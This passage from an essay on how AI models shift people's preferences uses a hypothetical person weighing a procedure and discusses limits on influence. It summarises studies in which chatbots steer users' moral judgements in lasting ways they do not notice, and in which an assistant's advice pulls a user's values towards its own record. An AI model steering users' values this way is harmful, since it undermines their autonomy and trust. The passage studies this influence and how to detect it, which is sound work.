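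The limit on influence would also help with the gradual treatment. Kanwal and Tran measure how far a person's preferences are at each moment from a baseline, such as what they would have been without the system. If Ruth's weight on pleasure could move at most 25 percentage points from its original 50 per cent, she could go to stage 2 but not stage 3. Their other limit, on the total over time, gives an odder result. If she stayed at stage 2, she would add 20 points every year and reach a limit of 100 after five years, even though she had stopped changing.

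Neither limit distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's current course includes addiction or violence, and that designers need further moral commitments about which changes count as improvements. Owen's recovery might change his preferences more than any sensible limit would allow for Ruth.

### Changes that happen in conversation

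An assistant can change people without offering them any procedure. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026) describes an experiment that compared a control group, at three points in time, with people whom a chatbot steered towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements. It reports that the changes were in the intended direction, specific to the topic and persistent, and warns that users may not notice the influence.

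Steering can be unintentional. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), three language models discussed dilemmas with people but made no recommendations and left the decisions to them. The participants' average value priorities still moved in a common direction, towards a more personal focus, and their favourable ratings of the conversations didn't reveal the shift. The shift was temporary and the dilemmas weren't the participants' own, so the study can't show how months of talking about one's own future would affect a person's values.

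If these results hold up, the person before the procedure isn't entirely independent of the assistant either. Ruth may have discussed bliss with it for half a year before she answers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a similar effect, in which an assistant gradually updates its record of a user's values while its advice pulls those values towards the record. Suppose Ruth's weight on pleasure rises to 70 per cent after her mother dies, but the assistant's record still has it at 50. If both figures move a tenth of the way towards each other at every step, they will converge on 60. The assistant will then predict her perfectly, partly because its advice has changed her values.

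Researchers who want to detect such influence need to know which changes to count. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, looks for cases where the system changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that "don't reflect the user's authentic values". This definition is reasonable when someone adopts a chatbot's opinion without thinking, but it is harder to apply to Ruth, because the dispute is about which of her values are authentic. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It suggests that later decisions deserve more weight if they come from further deliberation.

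Suppose Ruth says no to bliss in January and yes in July. If she has spent those months thinking about her life without her mother, her July answer should count for more. If she has mostly grown used to the assistant's way of describing the procedure, her January answer is probably the better guide. To tell which happened, someone other than the assistant would have to ask her what had changed her mind, and ideally would have asked for her reasons in January too.
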